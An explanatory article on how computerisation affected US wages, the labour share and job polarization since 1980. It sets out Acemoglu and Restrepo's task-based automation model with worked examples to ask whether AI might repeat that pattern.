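# Will AI's Productivity Gains Repeat What Computers Did to Wages and Jobs?

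## What happened to pay and jobs as computers spread?

From about 1980, rich countries adopted computers, software, computer-controlled machine tools, industrial robots and eventually the internet. This was the first digital revolution, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s may be the start of another. Over the same decades, many workers' pay grew slowly, and in the United States some groups' pay fell. Economists still dispute how much of this the technology caused. The answer matters for AI because the computer is the closest precedent for a machine that takes over parts of office and factory work in almost every industry at once.

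Some of the dispute arises because people measure different things. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs, including both capital and labour. A firm that buys every clerk a faster machine may raise output per hour without raising TFP, if the extra output only matches what the machines cost. A real wage is pay adjusted for changes in prices.

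### Pay before and after 1980

For a generation after the Second World War, American productivity and pay rose roughly together. *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) compares the two. It is published by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for stronger unions and higher wages. Between early 1948 and early 1973, productivity rose by 115% and the hourly pay of typical workers, including benefits, rose by 94%. Typical workers here are production and nonsupervisory employees, who make up about 80% of the private-sector workforce. The two then diverged, and between the end of 1979 and early 2026 productivity rose by 93% while the same group's pay rose by 34%.

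Pay came to depend far more on education after 1980. The college premium is the percentage by which graduates' hourly pay exceeds that of comparable workers who finished only high school. According to Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), this premium was fairly stable and wage inequality hardly changed in the mid-century, but both rose greatly from 1980. Workers with postgraduate degrees saw large real gains, while men who stopped at high school saw little or no gain. The real pay of men who never finished high school was about 15% lower by the late 2010s than in 1980. Women's pay diverged by education similarly, though women with few qualifications did not see losses as deep as the men's.

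The timing of wage changes is clearer when workers are ranked by wage instead of by schooling. The table shows the change in real hourly wages since 1979 at three points of the wage distribution, using figures from EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. A tenth of workers earn less than the 10th percentile wage, and half earn less than the median.

| Year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
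| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | −16.2% | −0.5% | +3.2% |
| 1996 | −14.4% | −1.3% | +11.8% |
| 2007 | −0.5% | +12.3% | +32.2% |
| 2014 | −1.0% | +11.2% | +37.0% |
| 2019 | +11.8% | +21.9% | +52.8% |
| 2025 | +28.6% | +30.0% | +64.1% |

The median worker in 1996 earned slightly less per hour than the median worker in 1979, and wages at the bottom did not rise above their 1979 level for good until 2015. Autor, Katz and Kearney, in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, found that the gap between the 90th percentile and the median grew steadily from 1980, while the gap between the median and the 10th percentile jumped in the first half of the 1980s and then levelled off or shrank. Low-paid workers therefore lost most of their ground to the median in about six years, at the start of the period, while computers went on spreading for decades. A single gradual cause does not easily explain both the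 early loss at the bottom and the steady widening at the top.

### The labour share

The labour share is the part of income or value added that goes to workers as wages and benefits. For most of the twentieth century, economists treated it as roughly constant. In the official Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) series, it was 65.8% in early 1947 and 62.8% at the end of 2000. It then fell to 56.0% by the end of 2011 and had recovered only to 58.4% by late 2016. The series excludes farms, government and nonprofits, and covers about three-quarters of the economy, according to BLS. Economist Timothy Taylor recalls on his blog, Conversable Economist (2024), that whenever the share dipped he told himself to wait a few years, because it had always bounced back, but it did not do so after the early 2000s.

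The size of the fall in labour's share of income depends heavily on how it is measured. A shopkeeper's income is partly a wage and partly a profit, and statisticians have to assume a split. An analysis published by BLS traced at least a third of the headline decline, and possibly half, to the agency's way of making that split; the rest was real. When national accountants began to count spending on software and other intellectual property as investment, measured income rose but wages did not, and one study that VoxEU cites attributes much of the reported decline to this change. The trend also depends on whether income is measured before or after subtracting depreciation (the wearing-out of equipment), which has sped up as firms have bought more short-lived computers. Some economists find that labour's share of income after depreciation has stayed within its historical range.

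Corporate data offer a partial check, because all corporate income goes either to employees or to owners of capital, with no self-employment income to classify. Employees' share of that income also fell, from 82.4% in 2000 to 77.9% in 2007 and 77.3% in 2019, according to EPI's *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap*. It therefore seems safe to accept that labor's share fell after 2000, though perhaps by less than the headline series implies.

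*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2024) documents declines in labor's share of income in the United States and other countries, and puts the US share in 2022 at its lowest since the Great Depression. The economics blog Money and Banking, in *Labor's Declining Share*, found that the latest figure was below the average up to 2000 in 95 of 130 countries. Within American business, manufacturing more than accounted for the fall between 1997 and 2014, while labor's share rose in professional and business services.

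Wage gaps between workers widened from about 1980, but the division of income between workers and owners shifted mainly after 2000. An account of what computers did has to explain the timing of both changes, or be presented as explaining only one.

### Which jobs shrank

Computers did not bring mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in 2000, then the lowest in decades, and it averaged below that in both 2018 and 2019. What changed was the mix of jobs. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, counted four groups of middle-paid occupations in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015): sales, office and administrative work, production work, and machine operation. In 1979 they made up 60% of American employment, and in 2012 they made up 46%. Employment grew among managers, professionals and technicians at the top, and in food service, cleaning, security and personal care at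 the bottom. Economists call this polarization. Goos, Manning and Salomons, in *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014), found that middle-paid occupations lost ground between 1993 and 2010 in all sixteen Western European countries they studied, including countries with far stronger unions than America's. (Whether the American pattern continued after 1999 is disputed.)

The best-known explanation comes from Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They treated a job as a bundle of tasks, or units of work that a person or a machine can do. Conventional software does only what a programmer has spelled out, so it can take over routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit rules, such as adding up a payroll, filing and retrieving records, or repeating the same weld. As computing power became cheaper, employers had more reason to give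 these tasks to machines. Software could not take over two other kinds of work. One was analysis, management and persuasion, which cheap information made more productive. The other was physical work in untidy surroundings, such as cleaning a hotel room, which nearly anyone can do but nobody could write a program for.

Routine tasks were concentrated in clerical and factory jobs in the middle of the pay scale, so the theory predicts a decline in those jobs. Autor, Levy and Murnane tested the theory using official ratings of what American occupations involved from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster also shifted faster from routine tasks to non-routine thinking work. This shift happened within occupations as well as between them. Secretaries, for example, did rather different work in 1998 than in 1970, though their job title was the same.

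Some people left work altogether. Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, notes that the share of men aged 25 to 54 who have a job or are looking for one has fallen since the 1970s and 1980s, most of all among men without degrees. Restrepo thinks it unlikely that people grew richer and chose leisure, and the wage record supports his view, since real pay stagnated or fell for these same men.

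### The Solow paradox

For fifteen years productivity did not soar, as it should have if computers were doing so much work. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and the puzzle is named after him.

Productivity grew quickly for only about a decade of the computer age. In EPI's data, net labour productivity, which is output per hour after subtracting depreciation, grew by 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1995, about 2.3% a year from 1995 to 2004, and about 1.0% a year from 2004 to 2019.

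Economists offered several explanations for the delay. Computers were at first too small a part of the total stock of machines and buildings to move the national figures much. Statisticians may also have missed improvements in quality. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compared the computer with the electric motor. Factories had electric power available from the 1880s, but the big gains came in the 1920s, once owners had rebuilt their plants around many small motors in place of one central steam engine. On this view, firms had to reorganise before computers could raise productivity much, and the revival after 1995 came once they had done so. A good part of that revival did come from producing ever cheaper computer equipment and using it in trades such as retail and wholesale.

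David's analogy explains what came next less well. The surge lasted about nine years, and growth then fell below its earlier rate just as smartphones and fast internet became common. Possible causes of this second slowdown include slow TFP growth, an ageing workforce, a shift of activity toward low-productivity sectors and, again, mismeasurement.

### Splitting the gap between productivity and pay

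Slow productivity growth limits what people can earn, but it cannot explain why typical pay grew even more slowly than productivity. A worked example using EPI's figures for 1979 to 2019 goes from productivity to the median worker's pay one step at a time. Pay here means hourly compensation (wages plus benefits).

| Series, 1979–2019 | Total growth | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net productivity, in output prices | 72.0% | 1.36% |
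| Net productivity, in consumer prices | 59.7% | 1.18% |
| Average pay, in consumer prices | 48.4% | 0.99% |
| Median pay, in consumer prices | 16.3% | 0.38% |

The first step, which changes only the price index, accounts for 19% of the gap. Statisticians adjust output for inflation using the prices of everything the economy produces, including machinery and office equipment, while workers spend their pay on consumer goods, rent and medical care. Consumer prices rose faster, so the same output was worth less to a household. EPI finds it curious that the sharp fall in information equipment prices never seemed to reach consumers, and takes no position on why.

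The fall in the labour share explains why average pay lagged productivity, and accounts for another 19% of the gap. Rising inequality among workers explains why median pay lagged the average, and accounts for the remaining 62%. The average includes the salaries of executives and surgeons, which grew much faster than the pay of the worker in the middle. If median pay had kept up with productivity, measured in consumer prices, it would have reached $32.71 an hour in 2019 instead of $23.72.

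Between 1979 and 1995, inequality among workers made up 66% of the gap and the labour share made up 13%. From 2000 to 2019, the labour share made up slightly more of the gap than inequality did, at 47.5% against 44.5%.

Critics of such charts often object to the price index, and the choice of index does matter for average pay. The most careful study of this question is *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada* (Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers, 2021). It finds that American productivity grew by 1.3% a year between 1976 and 2019. Average pay grew by 1.0% a year when adjusted with the consumer price index, but it matched productivity at 1.3% when adjusted with a broader measure, the personal consumption expenditures index. The median worker's pay lagged productivity whichever index was used, growing by 0.4%, 0.6% or 0.7% a year. Workers as a whole therefore did gain during the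 computer age, but the typical worker's pay grew at about half the rate of productivity at best.

Canada bought much the same computers as the United States, but its productivity grew by only 1.0% a year over the same period. Its median pay still grew by 0.3% to 0.5% a year, not far short of the American rate, and inequality among its workers rose less.

EPI blames the American gap on policy, saying governments tolerated high unemployment, let the minimum wage lag and failed to protect unions. That may be right, but the arithmetic above only divides the gap into parts and can't show what caused them. The 62% of the gap that comes from inequality among workers could reflect weaker unions, trade with China, a shortage of graduates or automation.

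### Is the link broken?

People often describe this as pay decoupling from productivity. That can mean either that productivity growth no longer raises typical pay, or that it still does but something else has been pushing pay down at the same time.

Greenspon and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing pay to the water level in a bucket, and productivity growth to the flow from a tap that fills it through a hose. The water level has hardly risen in forty years. If the hose leaks, faster productivity growth may not raise pay at all. If the bucket has a hole in the bottom, faster productivity growth still helps, although the hole should also be fixed.

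Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had proposed a test in *Productivity and Pay: Is the Link Broken?* The long-run gap is the same in both cases, so they looked at whether pay grows faster in the years when productivity does. In its simplest form the model is

pay growth = α + β × productivity growth

If β is 1, an extra percentage point of productivity growth comes with an extra point of pay growth, while a β of 0 means it comes with none. The constant α captures whatever steadily raises or lowers pay regardless of productivity. The economists average each series over three years because firms adjust pay slowly, and they control for unemployment because it reduces workers' bargaining power.

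Greenspon and colleagues' updated US estimates put β at 0.6 to 0.8 for average pay and 0.5 to 0.7 for median pay. For production and nonsupervisory workers, the range is wider, at 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the period and price index. All of these estimates are clearly different from zero. The link looks weaker in Canada, where β is 0.3 to 0.7 for average pay and there is no detectable link for median pay, though the median pay data are poor. The most likely reason is that Canada is a small open economy, so its wages depend heavily on conditions abroad. β was also lower when the economists ran the same test on individual US regions about as large as Canada.

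The years from 1995 to 2004, when productivity growth revived, fit this reading. In EPI's series, median pay was 1.2% above its 1979 level in 1995, 13.7% above it in 2004 and 16.3% above it in 2019. Most of the gain over those forty years therefore came between 1995 and 2004.

However, those years also began with very low unemployment, and EPI objected that small changes in how the model handles unemployment substantially weaken some of the results. If tight labour markets raise pay in the same years that productivity happens to grow quickly, researchers will struggle to separate the effects of the two on pay using a short series of annual data.

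A further limit, more important for the question of technology, is that β is an average over every source of productivity growth, from better management to new machines. It can be well above zero even if one technology raises output and lowers the pay of the people it replaces. If that technology spreads at a steady pace, its drag on wages ends up in α, where it looks like a force unrelated to productivity. Stansbury and Summers have fairly good evidence against the strong claim that growth no longer helps typical workers, but their method was not designed to rule out that computers helped hold pay down.

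### The narrowing at the bottom

Since the mid-2010s, wages have grown faster at the bottom than higher up, partly reversing the earlier trend. Between 2014 and 2019, real wages grew by about 13% at the 10th percentile and about 10% at the median. The difference in growth widened after the 2020 pandemic. EPI found that from 2019 to 2025, wages rose by 15.0% at the 10th percentile and 7.4% at the 90th.

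Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, estimated that this episode undid around a third of the four-decade rise in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay. The college premium fell as well. They attributed much of this to employers competing for scarce workers, which let young people without degrees leave badly paid jobs for better ones. The gains went mostly to people who switched employer, and low-paid workers did best in the states with the tightest labour markets. The gap narrowed even though employers had not given up any technology, because low pay also depended a good deal on how easily workers could find another job.

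Inflation offset some of the increase. The Cleveland Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, notes that wage growth in the lower half of the distribution exceeded 7% a year in late 2022 and early 2023, before adjusting for inflation. Prices also rose faster for poorer households. Even so, other research from the same bank found that real wages grew fastest for the bottom 40% of earners between 2019 and 2024.

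Arindrajit Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, which uses data up to November 2025, found that most of the narrowing in the wage gap was still in place, and that adjusting for workers' age, education and sex strengthened the result. But real wages at the bottom had stopped growing. EPI estimates that they fell by 0.3% in 2025, while the median rose by 0.8%. Fortune (2025) reported that in the Atlanta Fed's tracker, which follows the same individuals from one year to the next, wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter fell from 7.5% in 2022 to about 3.5%, without adjusting for inflation. Their wages were growing more slowly than those of better-paid groups.

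In other series, the turn comes earlier. O'Trakoun's *Rising Inequality at the Bottom* (2026) found that weekly earnings in the bottom tenth had been growing more slowly than the median since 2023, while EPI's hourly wage data still show the bottom gaining over that period. Weekly earnings also depend on hours, which may explain part of the difference. The Chicago Fed's *Topcoding and Measuring Wage Growth* (2026), with data to June 2026, shows that median real weekly wages began to fall in late 2024 for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and were falling in the three higher-paid quarters too by early 2026. These figures cover only people who still have jobs. If unemployment rises and hiring slows much further, Dube expects the lowest-paid workers' gains to be the most vulnerable.

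## How can a technology raise output and still lower some people's wages?

The real pay of the least educated American men fell after 1980, even as the economy produced far more per hour of work. Technology could have caused that fall only if it can raise total output and lower some people's pay at the same time. The main models economists used in the 1990s to study technology and pay do not allow this, but newer models, which break production into tasks, make it possible.

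### The older models

The standard model goes back to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen in the 1970s, and Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy developed it further in 1992. It has two kinds of workers:

output = G(A_H × H, A_L × L)

H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and A_H and A_L measure how productive technology makes each group. Technical change is skill-biased when A_H grows faster than A_L. If firms can fairly easily substitute one group for the other, this raises demand for graduates, and the college premium rises unless the supply of graduates keeps up.

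Suppose new software lets engineers design twice as many products. The engineers gain most, but somebody has to build the extra products, so demand for machinists rises too. Both groups earn more, even though the pay gap between them widens. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) points out that in the standard models, skill-biased technical change always raises the real wages of low-skill workers, even as it increases inequality.

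A related idea, capital-skill complementarity, is that equipment raises the productivity of skilled workers more than that of unskilled ones. In a well-known 2000 model by Per Krusell and colleagues, falling equipment prices widen the pay gap between the two groups because firms buy more equipment. But this idea also has trouble explaining why some workers' wages fall. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if an industrial robot is just a more productive piece of capital, its arrival raises real pay for every group of workers.

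Autor and Daron Acemoglu, a colleague at MIT, concluded in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* that the two-skill model had notable successes but did little to explain the falling real wages of low-skill workers, particularly men. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) calculate in *A task-based approach to inequality* that, in this model, total factor productivity has to rise by 0.83% for each 1% rise in skilled pay relative to unskilled pay. The pay gap grew so much that the model implies far more productivity growth than the United States had.

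A defender of the older models could reply that technology only widened the pay gap, while weaker unions, a lower minimum wage or imports pushed pay down at the bottom. Falling wages alone don't show whether that is right. But anyone who blames technology for the fall needs a different model of how technology affects wages.

### Production as a set of tasks

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, have developed such a model in papers since 2018. It extends Autor, Levy and Murnane's approach from single jobs to all of production. To make and sell a shirt, for example, people or machines have to design it, spin the yarn, weave and dye the cloth, keep the accounts, transport the goods and find customers.

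Output combines all these tasks, and λ (lambda) measures how easily one can replace another. If a task becomes 1% more expensive relative to the rest, firms use λ% less of it relative to the rest. Extra weaving is a poor substitute for missing dyeing, so economists usually assume λ is below 1.

Firms give each task to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost per unit. For a worker, that cost is the hourly wage divided by the amount done in an hour, so a clerk who earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time costs $3 an invoice. If a program can process an invoice for $2.10, the firm switches to the program and saves 30%. It would also switch at $2.95, though it would save less than 2%. Automation in this model is an advance that lets machines take over tasks that people did before. It differs from improving machines at tasks they already do, such as replacing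 a steam engine with an electric motor, which takes no work away from people.

A group's wage then depends on how much work there is for it to do. Leaving aside general improvements in the group's own productivity, the equation is

w = (y/l)^(1/λ) × Γ^(1/λ)

Here w is the group's real wage, y is total output, l is the number of workers in the group, and Γ (gamma) is the group's task share, meaning roughly the portion of all tasks that it performs, weighted by how productive it is at each. For small changes, and with a fixed number of workers, this becomes

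wage growth = (1/λ) × (output growth − percentage of task share lost)

The two terms in the bracket are the displacement effect and the productivity effect. The displacement effect is the loss of pay that comes from losing tasks. The same number of people now work on a narrower range of tasks, so they produce more of each than firms want at the old price, and the price has to fall. The productivity effect raises pay because automation cuts costs and raises output, which increases demand for every task that people still do.

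The exponent 1/λ magnifies both effects. If λ is 0.5, losing 1% of its task share lowers a group's wage by about 2% before any gain from higher output. Firms that can't easily replace dyeing with weaving will buy extra weaving only at a much lower price.

### A worked example

In a simple example, an economy has two groups of workers, and neither group can do the other's work. At first, group A earns 40% of all income, group B earns 60%, and none goes to machines. λ is 0.5. A new technology then takes over 5% of group A's task share and does those tasks 30% more cheaply.

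The gain in TFP is the value of the tasks that moved multiplied by the saving on them: 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

To find the wages, one more fact is needed. Competition forces the price of output down to its cost, and machines cost a fixed amount of output to make, so the saving has nowhere to go except into wages. The average wage, weighting each group by its share of income, must therefore rise by the same 0.6%. Call the growth of output g. A's wage grows by 2 × (g − 5%) and B's by 2 × g, so

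0.40 × 2 × (g − 5%) + 0.60 × 2 × g = 0.6%

This gives g = 2.3%. B's wage rises by 4.6%. A's wage falls by 5.4%, the sum of a −10% displacement effect and a +4.6% productivity effect.

If total income starts at $100, A's pay falls from $40 to about $37.84 and B's rises from $60 to $62.76, so workers together have $100.60. Output is $102.30, and the remaining $1.70 pays for the machines. The labour share has fallen from 100% to about 98.3%. A's loss of about $2.16 accounts for most of B's $2.76 gain. B earns more, without doing better work, because other tasks have become cheaper and more plentiful, which makes the tasks that only B can do relatively scarce.

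These figures are first approximations for a small change, and they are sensitive to λ. In *A task-based approach to inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo use a baseline λ of 0.8, in line with Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate for American industry. At that value, A's wage would fall by about 3%.

The same arithmetic applies when the new producer is a foreign factory instead of a machine. A phone company can have robots assemble its phones in the United States or ship the parts to Vietnam for assembly, and Acemoglu and colleagues treat the two as having the same effect on American assembly workers, provided trade balances. Group A can also be workers at any skill level. The spinning and weaving machines of the Industrial Revolution took over tasks from skilled artisans, as Restrepo (2023) notes in *Automation*, while robots and office software have mostly taken over tasks from people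 in middle-paid jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that AI may take over tasks that skilled workers now do, in which case it could narrow the pay gap.

### So-so automation

If the machines instead do A's tasks at the old cost, the saving is zero, TFP does not grow and the average wage can't rise. The same steps then give output growth of 2%, a 6% fall in A's wage and a 4% rise in B's. All the extra output goes to pay for the machines, so labour productivity rises but workers as a group are no better off.

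In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call technologies close to this case "so-so". Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human representatives but probably saved little once quality is taken into account, because most people consider it poor. They argue that such technologies threaten wages more than brilliant ones do, because brilliant technologies have a large productivity effect that helps offset the job losses.

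Whether a machine is so-so depends partly on the wages of the workers it replaces. The same robot saves more money where workers are scarce and expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this might explain why robots seem to have had better effects on labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the factory workforce is ageing quickly, than in the United States. But those countries also differ from the United States in many other ways.

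So-so automation can also produce large shifts in pay without the large productivity gains that the older models required. In the worked example, a TFP gain of 0.6% opens a ten-point gap between the two groups' wages, or 0.06% of TFP for each 1% of extra inequality. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that automation can account for the rise in the American college premium between 1963 and 1987 with TFP growth of as little as 0.6% a year, if it cuts the cost of a task by 30%, their figure for industrial robots. Such small gains are compatible with the weak productivity growth that puzzled Solow.

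A theory in which pay can diverge widely with almost no productivity growth will fit many histories, which is a reason for caution. Unless researchers separately measure which tasks machines took over and how much firms saved, they could attribute any mixture of rising inequality and poor productivity to so-so automation.

### When displaced workers compete for other jobs

Group A's loss is so large in the example because its workers can't move to other work. In practice, a machine operator can drive a van. As A's wage falls, firms have reason to give A some tasks that B used to do, which limits A's loss and reduces B's gain. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects.

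With two groups, the wage gap that opens up is A's lost task share divided by σ (sigma), the overall ease with which firms can replace one group with the other. σ includes both switching between tasks, which is λ, and moving tasks from one group to the other, so it is never smaller than λ. The average wage still rises by 0.6% with the 30% saving, and does not change with no saving. The table applies this to the example.

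| σ | A's wage, 30% saving | B's wage, 30% saving | A's wage, no saving | B's wage, no saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (nobody can move) | −5.4% | +4.6% | −6.0% | +4.0% |
| 1 | −2.4% | +2.6% | −3.0% | +2.0% |
| 2 | −0.9% | +1.6% | −1.5% | +1.0% |
| 5 | 0.0% | +1.0% | −0.6% | +0.4% |
| No limit | +0.6% | +0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Restrepo states that automation lowers a group's real wage only if its workers cannot easily move to other tasks and the saving is modest. The table is consistent with this, since A stops losing once σ reaches 5 if the saving is 30%, but still loses at that point if there is no saving. How large a saving counts as modest depends on how easily the workers can move. In the top row, where nobody can move, even machines that cost nothing would leave A's wage about 2% lower. The extra output would raise demand for A's remaining tasks, but not by enough to make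 up for the crowding.

With more than two groups of workers, people can lose pay even if none of their own work has been automated. If former machine operators look for warehouse jobs, warehouse wages fall, and some warehouse workers then look for cleaning jobs, which lowers cleaners' wages too. Acemoglu and colleagues record these effects in what they call a propagation matrix, a table with a row and a column for each group. Each entry shows how the row group's wage changes when demand falls for the column group's work. Large numbers on the diagonal mean that each group bears its own losses, and large numbers elsewhere mean that competing groups share them.

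Ripple effects make the harm harder to find. If displaced workers moved easily into other jobs, the pay gap between workers whose jobs were automated and other workers will be small. A small gap could therefore mean either that the technology did little or that the harm spread widely.

### New tasks

Automation alone would leave people doing less and less of the work, and the labour share would keep falling. For most of the past two centuries, it did not. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this to new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and in which people have an advantage over machines. For example, X-ray machines created the job of radiographer, and databases created the job of database designer.

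New tasks raise Γ in the wage equation, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. In the worked example, new work that fully restored A's task share would cancel the 10% displacement effect. New tasks also raise output, because firms adopt them only when they are worth more than they cost. Both effects raise the pay of the workers who get the new tasks, so their pay rises even if the output gain is small.

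The mechanisation of American farming shows both forces. Horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual labour, and labour's share of income in agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Farming was then about a third of the economy, but total demand for labour still rose as activity shifted to industry, where labour received a larger share of income. That share grew from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories created new kinds of jobs. Growth in clerical work followed later.

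The new tasks a technology creates can go to different people from those who lost the old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that if graduates have the advantage in the new tasks, those tasks widen the gap between skilled and unskilled pay, just as automating unskilled tasks does. Software that replaces filing clerks and creates jobs for programmers could leave labour's share of income unchanged and still make the clerks poorer.

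### What the results depend on

The example assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, that competition sets wages, and that firms can buy as many machines as they like at a constant cost. Dropping any of these assumptions changes the results, mostly in ways that are worse for workers.

The result depends heavily on full employment. If a minimum wage or a union contract prevents A's wage from falling, firms cut jobs instead. In the same example with A's wage fixed, A's employment falls by 4.5%, B's wage rises by only 1%, and output grows by 0.5%. Since the machines still cost $1.70, workers together end up with about $98.80 instead of $100. The economy is poorer even though each firm has cut its costs, because the people whom the machines replaced produce nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an argument by the French economist Pierre Cahuc that something similar happened in France, where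 a high minimum wage and rigid pay limited wage inequality but widened the employment gap between more and less educated people.

In a milder version, people can choose whether to work. If every 1% fall in pay leads 0.5% of a group to stop working, group A's wage falls by 2.4% and its employment by 1.2%. This combination is closer to what happened to American men without degrees than a fall in wages alone.

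The effect on the average wage depends on whether wages are competitive. If A's workers earned rents, meaning more than they could get in another available job, part of what a firm saves by replacing them is pay that they lose, so the average wage can fall even as the firm's costs fall. The average wage can also fall if firms face little competition and keep the saving as profit.

The assumption about machines is reasonable over a decade or two, because manufacturers can build more of them, but it may not hold over a few years. If the stock of machines is fixed, using them for A's tasks takes them away from other uses, so their price rises and their owners collect part of the saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) find in *The Race between Man and Machine* that with fixed capital, automation lowers employment and the labour share, and may lower wages. Wages can fall even when capital grows.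 In a working paper on capital and wages, Acemoglu describes an economy in which people save more, the extra capital goes into automating more tasks, and the wage falls at first.

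## How much of the rise in US wage inequality did automation cause?

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* and its supplement, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) made the main attempt to test the task model against history by measuring which workers lost tasks. They divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated how much of its work each group had lost to machines, and compared these losses with changes in the groups' pay between 1980 and 2016. Their central estimate is that automation accounts for about half of the change in relative pay between the groups.

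### Measuring lost tasks

No statistical agency counts the tasks that machines take over, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the number from each industry's labour share. When a machine replaces a welder, the welder's pay leaves the industry's wage bill but the value of the weld stays in its output, so labour's share of the industry's value added falls. To divide an industry's lost tasks among groups of workers, they assume that machines took over only routine tasks, and that within an industry machines took over the same fraction of every group's routine tasks.

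Suppose half of pay in carmaking goes to routine jobs, and automation cuts labour's share of value added there by 20% (from 70% to 56%, say). Machines must then have taken over 40% of the routine tasks. Men who finished only high school get 75% of their carmaking pay from routine jobs, so they lose 40% of that 75%, or 30% of their tasks in the industry.

A group's total loss adds up its losses across industries:

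task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (the group's specialisation in routine jobs there) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share due to automation)

or, in symbols,

D_g = Σ_i ω_gi × (r_gi / r_i) × a_i

Here ω_gi is the share of group g's pay that comes from industry i, and a_i is the fall in that industry's labour share. The middle term is r_gi, the fraction of the group's pay in the industry that comes from routine jobs, divided by r_i, the same fraction for all workers in the industry. For the men in carmaking, this ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and 1.5 × 20% gives the same 30%.

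If these men earn 60% of their pay in carmaking and 40% in shops, where they do an average amount of routine work and automation has cut labour's share by 5%, their task displacement is

0.6 × 1.5 × 20% + 0.4 × 1 × 5% = 20%

Graduates who divide their time between the same two industries, with a specialisation of 0.2 in carmaking and 0.5 in shops, would lose only 0.6 × 0.2 × 20% + 0.4 × 0.5 × 5% = 3.4% of their tasks.

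Data on where people worked come from the 1980 census, so later moves out of shrinking industries do not distort the measure. Routine jobs are roughly the most routine third of occupations, according to official job ratings. There are two versions of a_i. One uses the whole fall in labour's share in each of 49 industries between 1987 and 2016. The other uses only the part of that fall predicted by data on industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery.

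### Which groups lost tasks, and what happened to their pay

The table sorts the 500 groups into five bands by how many of their tasks they lost, using the first version of the measure. Pay is hourly and adjusted for inflation, and the employment rate is the share of people with a job.

| Band | Tasks lost | Change in pay, 1980–2016 | Change in employment rate (points) | Hourly pay in 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
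| Lowest | 4.8% | +26.5% | 0.0 | $26.90 |
| Second | 15.5% | +5.9% | −0.8 | $18.30 |
| Third | 21.0% | +3.1% | −3.7 | $17.30 |
| Fourth | 25.0% | −5.1% | −8.7 | $15.10 |
| Highest | 28.9% | −12.0% | −16.2 | $15.70 |

About 87% of the people in the lowest band had a college degree. Almost nobody in the highest band had one, and 99% of that band were men. Employment fell along with pay, as the task model predicts when some people respond to lower wages by leaving work.

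In a regression, each extra 10 percentage points of task displacement is associated with 11 to 17 percentage points less pay growth, depending on which other variables are included. Robohub's *Automation drives income inequality*, a news report on the paper, quotes Acemoglu as saying that "this single one variable" explains 50 to 70 percent of the changes between groups.

That leaves little of the rise to be explained by skill bias, the older idea that technology simply favours educated people. In a regression with schooling but no measure of displacement, schooling accounts for 75% of the variation in pay growth, and the pay of people with postgraduate degrees grows about 65% more than that of people who finished only high school. When displacement is included, schooling accounts for 4% of the variation and the postgraduates' advantage is about 3%. With the stricter measure of displacement,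 based on the technology data, the figures are 18% and about 15%. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the contribution of conventional skill bias at about 10% overall. On their reading, graduates pulled ahead mostly because machines took over other people's work, and much less because computers made graduates more productive.

Education and displacement are closely related, though, so their effects are hard to separate. If the regression also allows technology to favour people who were already well paid in 1980, displacement's share drops to between 41% and 48%. All of these percentages concern pay gaps between groups. They exclude differences among, say, white American-born men of the same age and education, and most of the gap between a chief executive and an ordinary manager with the same degree.

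### From relative pay to actual pay

These regressions cannot show whether automation lowered anyone's pay. They compare groups with each other, and the gains from higher output go to every group, so those gains end up in the regression's constant term along with everything else that affects all workers equally. Suppose one group lost 25% of its tasks and another lost 5%, and each point of displacement lowers relative pay by 1.6%. Automation then opened a gap of 32 points between them. That gap is consistent with pay rising by 8% in the first group and 40% in the second, or with pay falling by 32% in the first and not changing in the second.

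Ripple effects add a second problem, since they narrow the gaps between groups by spreading the harm.

To estimate automation's effect on actual pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo put their measure of displacement into the full model, which includes the productivity effect, shifts of activity between industries and ripple effects between groups. In the model, automation accounts for 50% of the change in relative pay between groups and 80% of the rise in the college premium. It lowers the real wage of men who never finished high school by 8.8%. Those men's pay fell by about 15% over roughly the same period, so by the model's estimate automation caused more than half of the fall. Automation raises total factor productivity by only 3.4% over the 36 years, or less than 0.1% a year.

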